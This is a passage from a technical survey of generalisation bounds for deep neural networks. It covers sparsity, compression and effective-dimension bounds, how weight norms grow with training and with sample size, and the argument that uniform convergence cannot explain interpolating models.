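Nong and Ledent tested the bound on CIFAR-10 with networks of three convolutional and five fully connected layers, trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They left out the logarithmic terms and widened the fully connected layers from 400 to 1,000 units. Both this bound and the low-rank one were much smaller than a bound that counts every weight. Nong and Ledent state that the bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks. For eight layers and 50,000 images, √(L · S/n) is below 1 only if fewer than 6,250 weights are non-zero, and the widest of these networks has more than 3 million weights.

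After 19 rounds of pruning, the ResNet-18 of Gonon and colleagues had about 230,000 non-zero weights left, but its L1 path norm was still about 10^17. With L = 18 layers, S = 230,000 non-zero weights and n = 1.27 million images, √(L · S/n) is about 1.8. The comparison is rough because the theorem does not cover skip connections and 1.8 leaves out constants and logarithms, but on this network a bound based on the number of non-zero weights overstates the generalisation gap far less than one based on the path norm.

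Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position of an image. On a 32 × 32 image, a layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels in and out has 36,864 weights. The layer's full matrix repeats each weight about 1,024 times, so its Frobenius norm is about 32 times that of the filter weights. Over 16 such layers, this makes the product of Frobenius norms too large by a factor of about 10^24. The convolutional versions of both bounds count each filter weight once, but they still include the spectral norm of the full matrix.

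### Normalisation layers

Most image classifiers also contain normalisation layers, which none of the bounds so far account for. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's average over the data and divides by the unit's standard deviation σ. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by 10 also multiplies σ by 10, so the network's function barely changes, but the product of spectral norms becomes ten times larger.

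*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying the product of spectral norms by the Lipschitz constant of every normalisation layer. For batch normalisation, that constant is at most 1 divided by the smallest σ in the layer. The paper instead uses the Euclidean norm of the vector of all the 1/σ, which is valid but larger than necessary. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the product of weight norms was about 10^50, and the 20 normalisation layers reduced it to about 10^25.

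Than's generalisation bound divides the input space into cells and multiplies the Lipschitz constant by the average distance between inputs in the same cell. Another term grows with the number of occupied cells divided by n, so the cells cannot be so small that every training image has its own. With a Lipschitz bound of 10^25, the generalisation bound is vacuous for any reasonable choice of cells. The analysis also omits the scale factors that normalisation layers usually learn, which can undo some of the reduction.

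The argument is weaker still for layer normalisation, the kind common in language models, which divides each vector by √(variance of its entries + ε), where ε is a small constant. The theorem uses the smallest standard deviation over all possible vectors, which is zero because a vector's entries can all be equal. The worst-case factor is therefore 1/√ε per layer, or about 316 for ε = 0.00001, and this raises the bound unless the analysis covers only vectors that real inputs produce.

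### Sensitivity measured on the training data

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, made such a restriction the centre of their method. If a much simpler network g gives nearly the same scores as the trained network f on every training example, then g has a low training error and too few free parameters to have overfitted. Suppose g has q parameters, each with at most v possible values, and its scores are within γ of those of f. Then, with high probability,

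true error of g ≤ (share of training examples on which f has margin at most γ) + O( √(q ln v/n) )

A linear classifier shows why a large margin makes compression possible. Suppose its weight vector and inputs have length 1 and its margin is γ. The compression keeps each weight c_i with probability 8c_i²/γ² and sets the rest to zero, scaling up the weights it keeps so that each weight's expected value is unchanged. On average, about 8/γ² weights survive, regardless of the original number. With a margin of 0.1, that is 800 weights, even out of a million, and the score on any one input probably changes by less than the margin.

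For a deep network, Arora and colleagues first recovered the PAC-Bayes bound with the product of spectral norms. They removed from each matrix all singular values smaller than a fraction δ of the largest one. If every layer amplifies the resulting error as much as its spectral norm allows, δ must be as small as

δ = γ/(3 · B · L · P_S)

For the random 20-layer network with B = γ, that is about 1.5 × 10^−11. Hardly any singular value of a random matrix is that small, so the method does not compress the network.

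Real networks don't amplify errors like this. Arora and colleagues added random noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had 10% of the signal's norm, and its relative size shrank rapidly through the later layers. It shrank because random noise spreads over all directions, while a trained layer stretches the signal's directions more than most others.

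They measure this with the layer cushion μ_l, the largest number for which every training example satisfies

‖W_l z‖ ≥ μ_l · ‖W_l‖_F · ‖z‖

where z is the vector that the example sends into layer l. A layer of rank 1 that lines up with every z has a cushion of 1. In the random network the cushion is about √2/44.7, or 0.03, and noise keeps the same size relative to the signal. The interlayer cushion μ_l→ is a similar number for the stretch of network from layer l to each later layer. The resulting bound on the compressed network's error has the main term

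Õ( √( a² L² · max‖f(x)‖² · Σ_l 1/(μ_l² μ_l→²) / (γ² n) ) )

where a measures how much the ReLU shortens a layer's vector, and the maximum is over the training inputs. The theorem also requires the later layers to respond almost linearly to noise of the relevant size. The actual length of the output has replaced B · P_S, the longest output that the spectral norms allow.

On the random network, with B = γ and n = 50,000, the main term is about 800, against about 2 × 10^11 for the PAC-Bayes bound with the product of spectral norms. Training should increase the cushions and lower the figure further. Arora and colleagues report bounds on trained networks that are orders of magnitude better than earlier ones and better than those from counting weights. But for a network with 30 weights per training example, a bound can be better than one from counting weights and still be vacuous.

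The guarantee applies to the compressed network g, not to the original network f. The two agree on the training set, but the theorem allows them to differ on new inputs. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends the bounds to f with a new compression framework. Arora and colleagues also allow the compression to use any information fixed before training, such as the random starting weights. One can then compress only the change in the weights, which brings the distance from initialisation into the bound.

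Wei and Ma (2019) used another technique, loss augmentation, which covers the trained network directly. It replaces the error count with a stricter loss that equals the original as long as the vectors inside the network stay below chosen lengths, and rises to its maximum when they exceed them. The new loss is never smaller than the original, so a bound on it also bounds the true error. The two losses agree on the training examples if the limits are generous enough. The proof does not need to handle inputs that produce very long internal vectors, because the new loss is constant there.

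Ledent and colleagues use a simple form of this to replace the lengths that the spectral norms allow with the longest vectors measured on the training set. For layer l, the factor B · P_S becomes

(longest training vector entering layer l) · ‖W_l‖ · ‖W_(l+1)‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖

In the random network, the vectors entering layer 11 are about as long as the input, while the spectral norms of the first ten layers would allow them to be 32,768 times as long. But the first layer's term does not change, because it still includes the spectral norms of all the layers after it. The remedy is to choose a small p for the early layers, which makes the norms almost irrelevant there, and a larger p for the later ones. Wei and Ma also replace the remaining spectral norms with measured sensitivities. In the tests by Nong and Ledent, adding measured vector lengths raised the best values of p, as expected if the norm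 terms had become more useful.

### Norms inside a logarithm

Another way to tame a product of norms is to take its logarithm. Long and Sedghi (2019) proved a bound that, as Nong and Ledent give it, is of order

√( (L/n) · (number of weights) )

The proof again covers all the networks with a finite list, this time by laying a grid over the space of weights. If a small change in the weights can change the output by up to P_S times as much, the grid must be P_S times finer. With N weights, the length of the list grows like P_S^N, and its logarithm like N · ln P_S. Since P_S is a product over the layers, ln P_S is a sum over them, which explains the factor L. Even the random network's product of Frobenius norms, 10^33, would enter the bound only as its logarithm, about 76.

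However, the bound again depends on the number of weights. For 20 layers of width 1,000 and 50,000 examples, it is about 89 before constants. It is useful when there are many more examples than weights. Otherwise it has the problem that Zhang and colleagues demonstrated with random labels.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, keep the norms out of the main term but count something smaller than the weights. Every network gets its own complexity, which depends on how much of a prior distribution lies near it. If a ball of radius ε around network f has prior probability π, the gap is at most a constant times

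ε + √( ln(1/π)/n )

plus a small term for unlucky draws, and one can choose the best ε for each network. For n = 50,000 and a ball with prior probability 2^−1000, the square root is about 0.12. The distance here measures how differently two networks generalise, so a ball can contain many networks with very different weights. Unlike a standard PAC-Bayes bound, the result holds for the trained network itself, without added noise.

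For fully connected networks, this leads to a bound of order

√( (1/n) · Σ_l (h_l + h_(l−1)) · d_l )

where h_l is the width of layer l and d_l is the effective dimension of the vectors entering it. The effective dimension is a smoothed version of the rank, which counts only the directions in which those vectors vary enough to matter. If the variation is concentrated in a few directions, the norms change this count only logarithmically. Li and Xu prove that the improvement over bounds with products of spectral norms can be exponential. In their experiments the bound fell as networks got larger, and most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension near zero.

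The general theorem is hard to apply in practice because d_l depends on the vectors that new data would produce as well as those from the training set. A second theorem uses only the training set, but it assumes that the main directions in the training vectors match those in new data. Li and Xu leave open whether ordinary regularity conditions on the features guarantee this. They suggest holding back part of the data as one way around the problem.

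The table compares bounds based on counts for a network of 20 layers of width 1,000 and n = 50,000. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| What the bound counts | Formula | Value | What would bring it below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 million weights | √(L · weights/n) | 89 | fewer than 2,500 weights |
| Non-zero weights, 1% of the total | √(L · S/n) | 8.9 | fewer than 2,500 non-zero weights |
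| Matrices of rank 10 | √(L²hr/n) | 8.9 | nothing, since rank 1 gives 2.8 |
| Vectors of effective dimension 10 | √(Σ 2h · d/n) | 2.8 | an average dimension below 1.25 |

These values are many orders of magnitude smaller than the norm products, but a network of this size would have to be extremely simple for any of them to guarantee anything.

### Bounds that do beat guessing

Some bounds for overparameterised networks are small enough to be useful, but most of them do without a general formula in the norms. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) took the two-class MNIST network with 600 hidden units on which the path-norm bound had failed, and searched numerically for a Gaussian distribution over the weights that made a PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. The bound compares this distribution with a fixed one centred on the random starting weights. For a network that draws its weights afresh from the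 optimised distribution for each prediction, the bound guaranteed an error of at most about 16%, and the test error was about 3%. The original network, without noise, had a test error of about 2%, but the theorem does not cover it. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the bounds also rose as the networks got wider.

Biggs and Guedj (2022) obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for two-layer networks whose main term contains Frobenius norms but not the width. Ledent and colleagues note that the bounds apply to two smooth activation functions but not to the ReLU, and that the training error is an average over random networks. Versions for a single fixed network include a factor that depends on the width.

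Compression gives small bounds for larger networks. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained networks in a small random subspace of the weights, rounded the result and measured how many bits it took to store. A network that K bits describe has a generalisation gap of at most about √(K ln 2/(2n)), so guaranteeing a gap below 0.3 with 50,000 images requires a description of at most about 13,000 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes. The guarantee covers the compressed network, which has fixed weights but is not the network that ordinary training would produce. Lotfi and colleagues later obtained non-vacuous bounds for compressed language models. Li and Xu point out that such bounds depend on the prior probability of one exact network, while theirs counts all the networks near it. Even a small compression bound may not track how the generalisation gap varies between networks.

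## How weight norms grow when networks fit every example

Norm-based bounds divide a norm by the margin γ and by √n, so they shrink with more data only if the ratio of norm to margin grows more slowly than √n. In practice, norms keep rising as training continues past interpolation, and they are larger when the training set is larger. Dividing by the margin largely cancels the growth over training time but not the growth with n.

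### Why cross-entropy has no finite minimum

With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is an example's margin. The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. At a margin of 10 it is still about 0.000045. If a linear predictor classifies every training example correctly, doubling its weight vector w doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example, so no finite w minimises the loss.

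The weights grow slowly. Take a single example with input 1 and label +1, and use the simpler loss e^(−w), which is close to the logistic loss at large margins. Under gradient flow from w = 0, the weight is ln(1 + t) at time t. It reaches 6.9 at time 1,000 and 13.8 at time 1,000,000.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general version for linear predictors. If some linear predictor fits all the training examples, gradient descent with a small enough step size gives

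w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. An example with margin m enters the gradient with weight of about e^(−m), so late in training only the examples with the smallest margins still matter. The direction of w therefore approaches the one with the largest margin per unit of length. The margin per unit of length falls short of its maximum by an amount that shrinks only like 1/ln t, while the training loss shrinks like 1/t.

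The same group trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay and kept going long after it had fitted every image.

| Passes through the data | Norm of the last layer | Training error | Loss on held-out images | Error on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

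The norm doubled while the held-out error fell. The held-out loss also more than doubled, because larger weights make the network more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Anyone judging the network by its norm alone would conclude that the extra training had harmed it.

### What dividing by the margin repairs

As with a linear predictor, scaling up the weights does not by itself change the bound. If every weight in an L-layer ReLU network without biases grows by a factor of c, the margins and the product of norms both grow by a factor of c^L, so their ratio stays the same. For a 10% increase in a 20-layer network, that factor is about 6.7.

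Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analysed how training also changes the direction of the weights. They divide the smallest training margin by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights, and call the result the normalised margin. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network fits every example, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient flow, and it converges to the actual one. The norm ‖θ‖ grows only like (ln t)^(1/L).

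This puts a ceiling on the norm term in the peeling bounds. For a fixed sum of squared weights, the product of Frobenius norms P_F is largest when all layers have equal norms, so

P_F/γ ≤ 1/(L^(L/2) · normalised margin)

where γ is the smallest training margin. As the normalised margin rises, the ceiling comes down, and longer training on the same data cannot make the ratio grow without limit. On MNIST, a convolutional network's normalised margin was still rising after 10,000 passes through the data, when it stood at about 0.00018. A second run, in which Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, reached about 0.0012.

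*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the linear result to explain generalisation. When inputs have more coordinates than there are examples, infinitely many directions fit the training data, and some of them predict poorly on new data. Gradient flow converges to the direction with the largest margin, which makes the linear bound ‖w‖B/(γ√n) smallest.

The argument is sound for a fixed training set, but the ratio ‖w‖/γ at the largest margin equals the length of ŵ, which must satisfy one condition per training example. Adding an example can lengthen ŵ or leave it unchanged, but never shorten it. The bound therefore improves with more data only if this length grows more slowly than √n. For deep networks, the growth rate has to be measured in experiments.

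### Ten times the data and a larger bound

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected ReLU networks with 5 layers of width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, so the weights changed after every image. Whatever the size of the training set, they trained on cross-entropy until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. With γ = 10 in the bounds, at most 1% of the training examples therefore fall below the margin.

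| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times as many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | 2.7 times smaller |
| Distance from initialisation | at least n^0.4 | at least 2.5 times larger |
| Product of spectral norms | about n | about 10 times larger |
| Bounds with the product of spectral norms | at least n^0.68 | at least 4.8 times larger |

The last row covers the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayes bound that Neyshabur and colleagues derived in 2017, both with distances measured from initialisation. The PAC-Bayes version is, up to constants and logarithms,

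(B · L · √h/(γ√n)) · P_S · √( Σ_l ‖W_l − W_l⁰‖_F²/‖W_l‖² )

where P_S is the product of spectral norms and W_l⁰ is layer l at the start of training. The quantities B, L, h and γ are the same for every n. P_S contributes a factor of n. The distances in the last term grow as n^0.4, but each is divided by a spectral norm. Since five of these norms multiply to give n, each grows as about n^0.2 on average, and the last term grows as about n^0.2. The numerator therefore grows as n^1.2, and dividing by √n leaves n^0.7, close to the measured 0.68.

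The bound would fall as fast as the test error only if its numerator grew no faster than n^0.07. A bound based only on the number of weights is vacuous for these networks, but it falls as 1/√n because its numerator does not depend on n. Using norms instead makes the numerator grow with n.

Measuring distance from a better reference point than the starting weights does not stop it growing with n. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on separately drawn training sets, and the distance between the two solutions also grew with n, even when both networks saw the same images in a different order. Yet every network on the straight line between two solutions from different training sets had the same test error as the two ends, so the weights were spreading over a wider region without affecting accuracy.

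Another possible explanation, a gap between training and test margins, cannot account for bounds that rise with n. A network could raise its scores in tiny regions around the training images and leave its predictions elsewhere unchanged. Its training margins would then be much larger than its test margins, and a margin bound would have to be large to cover the difference. But Nagarajan found that the difference between the average training and test margins shrank as n^−0.33 and was well below 10 for large n.

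### Where the growth weakens

Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the measurement with one setting changed at a time.

| Change | Growth of the bounds with n |
|---|---|
| None | at least n^0.68 |
| Width 128 | at least n^0.94 |
| Width 2,000 | at least n^0.79 |
| γ set to the median training margin | at least n^0.48 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | about n^−0.07 |
| Batch size 32 | about n^−0.23 |

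Using the median margin counts half of the training examples as errors, which adds about 0.5 to the bound on test error. The bounds still grew with the number of training examples n, because the median margin rose only as about n^0.2. With one hidden layer the bounds were almost flat, while the test error fell as n^−0.35.

Batch size is the main limit on how widely the finding applies. Few people train with batches of one image, and with batches of 32 the bounds fell as n grew, though more slowly than the test error. Ten times the data reduced the bounds by a factor of 1.7 and the test error by a factor of 2.8. At a fixed n of 16,384, larger batches made the bounds about 100 times smaller but slightly raised the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the updates, which carries the weights further from where they started.

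They also tested whether the norms grew because cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights. They trained instead with the squared loss, which can have one, and stopped when the average loss reached 0.05. The distance from initialisation still grew as about n^0.35 and the product of spectral norms as about n^0.32, while the test loss fell as n^−0.38. With a fixed margin, these exponents would make the PAC-Bayes bound rise as about n^0.1. Replacing cross-entropy therefore removed most of the growth in the product of spectral norms, but enough remained to cancel the gain from more data.

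None of these networks were trained with weight decay or any other explicit penalty on the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their results do not rule out better behaviour under explicit regularisation.

### Label noise in kernel machines

A year earlier, Belkin, Ma and Mandal had found norms that grow with n in a simpler model, the kernel machine (*To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, 2018). A kernel machine is a linear predictor applied to a fixed, often infinite, list of features of the input. The kernel K(x, z) is the inner product of the feature lists of x and z, so there is no need to write the features out. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The predictor's norm is the length of its weight vector over all the features, and the linear bound applies to it.

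Their theorem assumes label noise, meaning that the input does not always determine the label. Take any function from the Gaussian kernel's class that classifies all n training examples correctly, with a margin above some fixed t on a fixed share of them. With high probability its norm exceeds

A · exp(B · n^(1/d))

where d is the number of input coordinates and A and B are positive constants that depend on t. This lower bound grows faster than any power of n, so every bound that divides a power of the norm by a power of n eventually diverges.

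The proof uses a generalisation bound to show that the norm must be large. A function that fits noisy labels has zero training loss, while the noise keeps its true loss above some positive level. The flexibility of the class of functions with norm at most R grows only like (ln R)^d. When the number of examples n is much larger than (ln R)^d, training loss and true loss must be close for every function in the class, so none of them can fit the noise. Fitting the noise therefore requires (ln R)^d to be at least of order n, which means R must be at least exponential in n^(1/d).

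With many coordinates, however, n^(1/d) hardly grows. For d = 50 it rises from 1.15 at n = 1,000 to 1.32 at n = 1,000,000. The theorem gives little idea of what to expect at realistic sizes, so the experiments are more informative.

Belkin and colleagues generated data with 50 coordinates and two classes that the first coordinate separates almost perfectly. Flipping 1% of the labels at random increased the norm of the fitted predictor more than tenfold, yet the predictor's test error stayed close to the best that the noise allows. In a second data set the classes overlapped, so even the best possible classifier was wrong 15.9% of the time. Adding label noise barely changed the norm, presumably because the data were already noisy. Real data followed the same pattern. On MNIST, which has clean labels, 1% label noise raised the norm significantly. On TIMIT, a set of speech sounds that are hard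 to tell apart, adding 10% label noise made little difference.

In kernel machines, a small amount of noise can inflate the norm without much harm to the predictions. Nagarajan and Kolter saw norms grow on MNIST without adding noise, so noise cannot be the only cause. Another cause, mentioned by Belkin and colleagues, is that a classifier's target jumps from one label to another at the boundary between classes, and no finite-norm function in a smooth kernel's class can jump. The norm must therefore diverge as the training set grows, even when the labels are clean, although their theorem does not establish how fast.

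### The choice of norm and the choice of solution

In linear regression, we can calculate which norms grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this case is simpler than classification because exact solutions with finite weights exist, so training converges to a particular weight vector and not just a direction. Any growth in the norms then comes from increasing the sample size n.

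Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, studied data in which each label is a linear function of d independent Gaussian coordinates, plus noise. With d larger than n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. They pick the one with the smallest ℓ_p norm,

‖w‖_p = (Σ_j |w_j|^p)^(1/p)

for some p above 1 and at most 2. A value of p near 1 selects solutions that put most of their weight on a few coordinates, while p = 2 spreads the weight out. They then measure the selected solution with a different norm, ℓ_r, where r lies between 1 and p.

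The outcome depends on whether r is above or below 2(p − 1). The simplest case, in which only one coordinate affects the label, shows where this threshold comes from:

1. Let c_j be the sum over the training examples of coordinate j times the label. The weight w_j in the selected solution is roughly proportional to |c_j|^(1/(p−1)).
2. For the one coordinate that matters, c_j grows like n. For an irrelevant coordinate the terms have random signs, so c_j grows only like √n.
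3. An irrelevant weight is therefore smaller than the relevant one by a factor of n^(1/(2(p−1))).
4. The theorem lets d grow in proportion to n, so there are about n irrelevant weights, up to a constant. Their combined ℓ_r norm is of order n^(1/r − 1/(2(p−1))).

When r is below 2(p − 1), the exponent in the last step is positive and the ℓ_r norm keeps growing with n. When r is above 2(p − 1), the irrelevant weights become negligible and the norm levels off at a value set by the relevant weight. For p = 1.9 the threshold is 1.8, so the solution's ℓ_1 norm grows as about n^0.44 while its ℓ_1.9 norm levels off. For p = 1.1 the threshold is 0.2, so every ℓ_r norm with r ≥ 1 levels off.

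All this holds only when n is large enough for the relevant coordinate to stand out. With too few examples, the irrelevant coordinates dominate because there are so many of them, and for fixed d all these norms grow roughly as √n. A bound that divides such a norm by √n then stays flat as examples are added. Ignoring constants, the change comes at n ≈ d^(2(p−1)/p). Zhang and Louis ran experiments with d = 50,000. At p = 1.5 the formula gives about 1,400 examples, and the norms with r above 1 levelled off near that point. At p = 1.9 it gives about 28,000, and the norms were still growing throughout the range they tested. When they spread the signal over 50 coordinates instead of one, the norms levelled off at a larger n.

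Training a neural network involves no explicit choice of p, but it can select a solution as if p had been chosen. Zhang and Louis showed this with diagonal linear networks, in which each weight of a linear predictor is a product of several trainable numbers. Gradient descent behaves roughly as if p were near 1 when the starting values are small, and near 2 when they are large. After they matched starting values to p, the norms levelled off or kept growing much as in the regression experiments. With a single relevant coordinate and small starting values, the ℓ_1.1 norm quickly levelled off at every learning rate when the labels were exact. When the labels were noisy, a higher learning rate made this norm rise steadily and level off later.

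The theorem covers Gaussian inputs, the squared loss and exact fits, and the results for diagonal networks are experimental. Neither covers classification or ReLU networks. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, suggest that something similar happens in a ResNet-50, whose path norm can fall steadily or change direction as n grows, depending on the optimiser and learning rate. They offer this as an analogy, without proof.

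## Whether uniform convergence can explain interpolating models

On MNIST, norm-based bounds grew with the size of the training set while the test error fell. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the cause was uniform convergence itself and that better norms would not help. To show this, they constructed a learning problem, simple enough to solve by hand, in which a linear predictor does well on new data but every uniform convergence bound of the usual kind fails.

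### One gradient step on mostly noise

Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n in K dimensions, with K a small constant. The noise part z has D coordinates, where D is much larger than n. These coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so ‖z‖² is close to 32. The noise is unrelated to the label, and the signal alone separates the two classes perfectly.

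The predictor starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step, with learning rate 1, to increase the label times the score on every example. This step adds y_i x_i to the weights for each training example x_i, so that

signal weights = 2n · u

noise weights = Σ y_i z_i

The margin on an input then has up to three contributions:

1. The signal adds 2n · 2 · ‖u‖² = 4.
2. On a training example, the example's own noise is part of the noise weights and adds ‖z_i‖², or about 32.
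3. The noise of the other examples adds a random amount of about ±32√(n/D), which is small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

If D is 1,000 times n, the random amount is about ±1. Training examples then have margins of about 36 and new examples have margins of about 4, so the predictor fits every training example and gets about 4 in 100,000 new ones wrong.

The signal weights have length 2√n and the noise weights have length √(32n), so the whole weight vector has length 6√n. The inputs have length B ≈ 5.7, and the training margin γ is 36. The √n in the weight norm cancels the √n in the denominator of the linear bound 2‖w‖B/(γ√n), so the bound is about 1.9 for every n.

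Better constants would not make this bound useful. With its signal weights set to zero, the same predictor still fits every training example, with margins of about 32, but gets half of all new examples wrong. Its norm is then √(32n), so the linear bound gives 2.0 for it, compared with 1.9 for the original. Any correct bound proportional to ‖w‖B/(γ√n) must be at least 0.5 for the modified predictor, and so at least 0.47 for the original.

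### Flipping the noise

That argument covers only one kind of norm bound. Nagarajan and Kolter ruled out every bound based on two-sided uniform convergence, which also limits how far the training error can exceed the true error.

Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in a training set S, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a new set S′. Gaussian noise is symmetric about zero, so S′ is exactly as likely a training set as S. But the predictor trained on S misclassifies every example in S′, because each example's own noise now pushes the output towards the wrong label.

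| Input | Signal | Own noise | Margin, give or take 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | +32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise flipped | 4 | −32 | −28 |

To make the negative result as strong as possible, Nagarajan and Kolter considered the smallest class that could still give a guarantee. The analyst picks a collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, and the class contains only the predictors that the algorithm learns from those sets. The bound is the largest difference between the true error of any predictor in the class and its training error on any set in the collection.

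For a random training set S, four things could go wrong with the argument:

- S is outside the collection, with probability at most δ.
- S′ is outside the collection, also with probability at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
- The predictor trained on S has a true error above ε, with probability at most δ.
- That predictor gets some example in S′ right, with probability below δ.

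These probabilities add up to less than 4δ. For δ up to 1/4, some training set S must therefore lie outside all four events. Its predictor is in the class, S′ is in the collection, and the predictor has a true error of at most ε but an error of 1 on S′, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. Discarding the flipped sets does not help, because every set is the flipped version of another, and discarding half of all training sets would leave a guarantee that fails half the time.

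The theorem requires D to be at least of order n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/ε). The same reasoning covers bounds that give each predictor its own value, such as one proportional to its norm, and margin bounds. For any threshold γ, the bound plus the share of training examples with margins below γ cannot stay under 1/2 with probability 1 − δ, so the guarantee is no better than random guessing. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that the standard ways of transferring PAC-Bayes bounds from noisy networks to a single network are effectively two-sided, although PAC-Bayes bounds look one-sided. One of these methods gives a bound of at least about 0.22 in this example, however small the true error.

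The linear example needs more noise coordinates than training examples. Nagarajan and Kolter also analysed an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which only the output weights are trained. In that network, the number of noise coordinates needs to grow only like ln n.

### Two spheres

Nobody can write down the weights that stochastic gradient descent finds in an ordinary ReLU network, so Nagarajan and Kolter studied that case experimentally. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates. One class is distributed uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1, both centred on the origin. A network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units learned to separate the classes from between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, using batches of 64 and the same stopping rule as the MNIST experiment.

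Test error fell roughly as 1/√n. The bad data set comes from moving every training point straight in or out to the other sphere and switching its label. It has the same distribution as a fresh training set, because the points are still spread evenly over the two spheres. The trained network misclassified all of it, even with more than 60,000 training points. The rest of the argument is the same as for the linear predictor, so a two-sided uniform bound is nearly vacuous here too.

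Both results are possible because a moved point is only 0.1 away from the original, whereas two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart. Fitting a training point bends the network's decision boundary around that point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. New points almost never fall in these regions. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large deep networks generally have boundaries like this, simple overall but with small irregularities near the training data.

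The lower bound no longer applied with an outer radius of 2, because the network classified both the test data and the moved points perfectly. The effect also weakens when the training set is too large for the network. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the boundary is still irregular in these cases, and they sketch an informal argument that bounds valid for a range of distributions would still fail. The construction requires knowing the data distribution exactly, and nobody knows it for photographs.

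### A failure in the harmless direction

The flipped data set shows a good predictor doing badly on one particular sample, whereas a guarantee of good performance requires that no bad predictor does well on the training data. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, and Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, both raise this objection. Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but noted that existing proofs control both directions and that they knew of no easy way to make them one-sided.

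Zhou and colleagues add that an argument of this type can never rule out one-sided bounds. If an algorithm does well, one can define the typical training sets as those from which it learns a good predictor. Every predictor learned from these sets then has a low true error, so the one-sided bound is small. This does not explain the low error, because the choice of training sets already assumes it. A useful one-sided bound would have to start from a property that one can check without knowing the true error, such as a small norm.

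### A simpler stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, kept two-sided uniform convergence but applied it to a different predictor. For a trained predictor f and any stand-in g,

gap of f = (true error of f − true error of g) + (gap of g) + (training error of g − training error of f)

The idea is to choose a g that fits the training data slightly less closely than f but belongs to a class for which uniform convergence works. The other two terms need separate arguments.

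In the one-step linear example, the obvious stand-in is the predictor without its noise weights. It has only K weights, so its generalisation gap is small, and a direct calculation with Gaussians shows that the noise weights change the true error by at most ε. Nagarajan and Kolter had mentioned this smaller predictor and concluded that no uniform bound could extend its guarantee to the original. Their conclusion is compatible with the stand-in argument, which extends the guarantee through the Gaussian calculation instead of uniform convergence.

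One of the two cases Negrea and colleagues worked out is a classifier on strings of 0s and 1s that errs only on its training inputs with every bit reversed. It fits the training data and almost never errs on new inputs. But it gets every example wrong in the reversed data set, which is just as likely as the real one, so two-sided uniform convergence gives a bound close to 1. The stand-in replaces the first k bits of each training input with random bits and averages over the replacements. With 1,000 training examples of 100 bits each, replacing 20 bits is enough to bring their bound on the average gap down to about 0.014.

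The other case is linear regression with noisy labels and more coordinates than examples, where the error is the squared difference between prediction and label. The predictor of interest has the smallest norm among those that fit every label exactly. The stand-in is the smallest-norm predictor for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The stand-in's gap goes to zero when the inputs are Gaussian and their variance is spread suitably over the coordinates. Negrea and colleagues first claimed this under weaker conditions, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem uses the conditions from an earlier direct analysis by Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler.

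This approach splits the gap into a part that uniform convergence explains and a part that it does not. In the regression case, the second part does not shrink, because the stand-in's training error is the average squared noise in the labels. The method also does not identify a low norm as the reason for good predictions.

### Low-norm functions that fit every example

Zhou and colleagues aimed to connect the norm to the error. They studied linear regression with a fixed number of signal coordinates, each with variance 1, and a huge number of junk coordinates that have no effect on the label. The junk coordinates have total variance λ, which grows more slowly than the sample size n. The labels contain noise of variance σ², so no predictor can have an expected squared error below σ².

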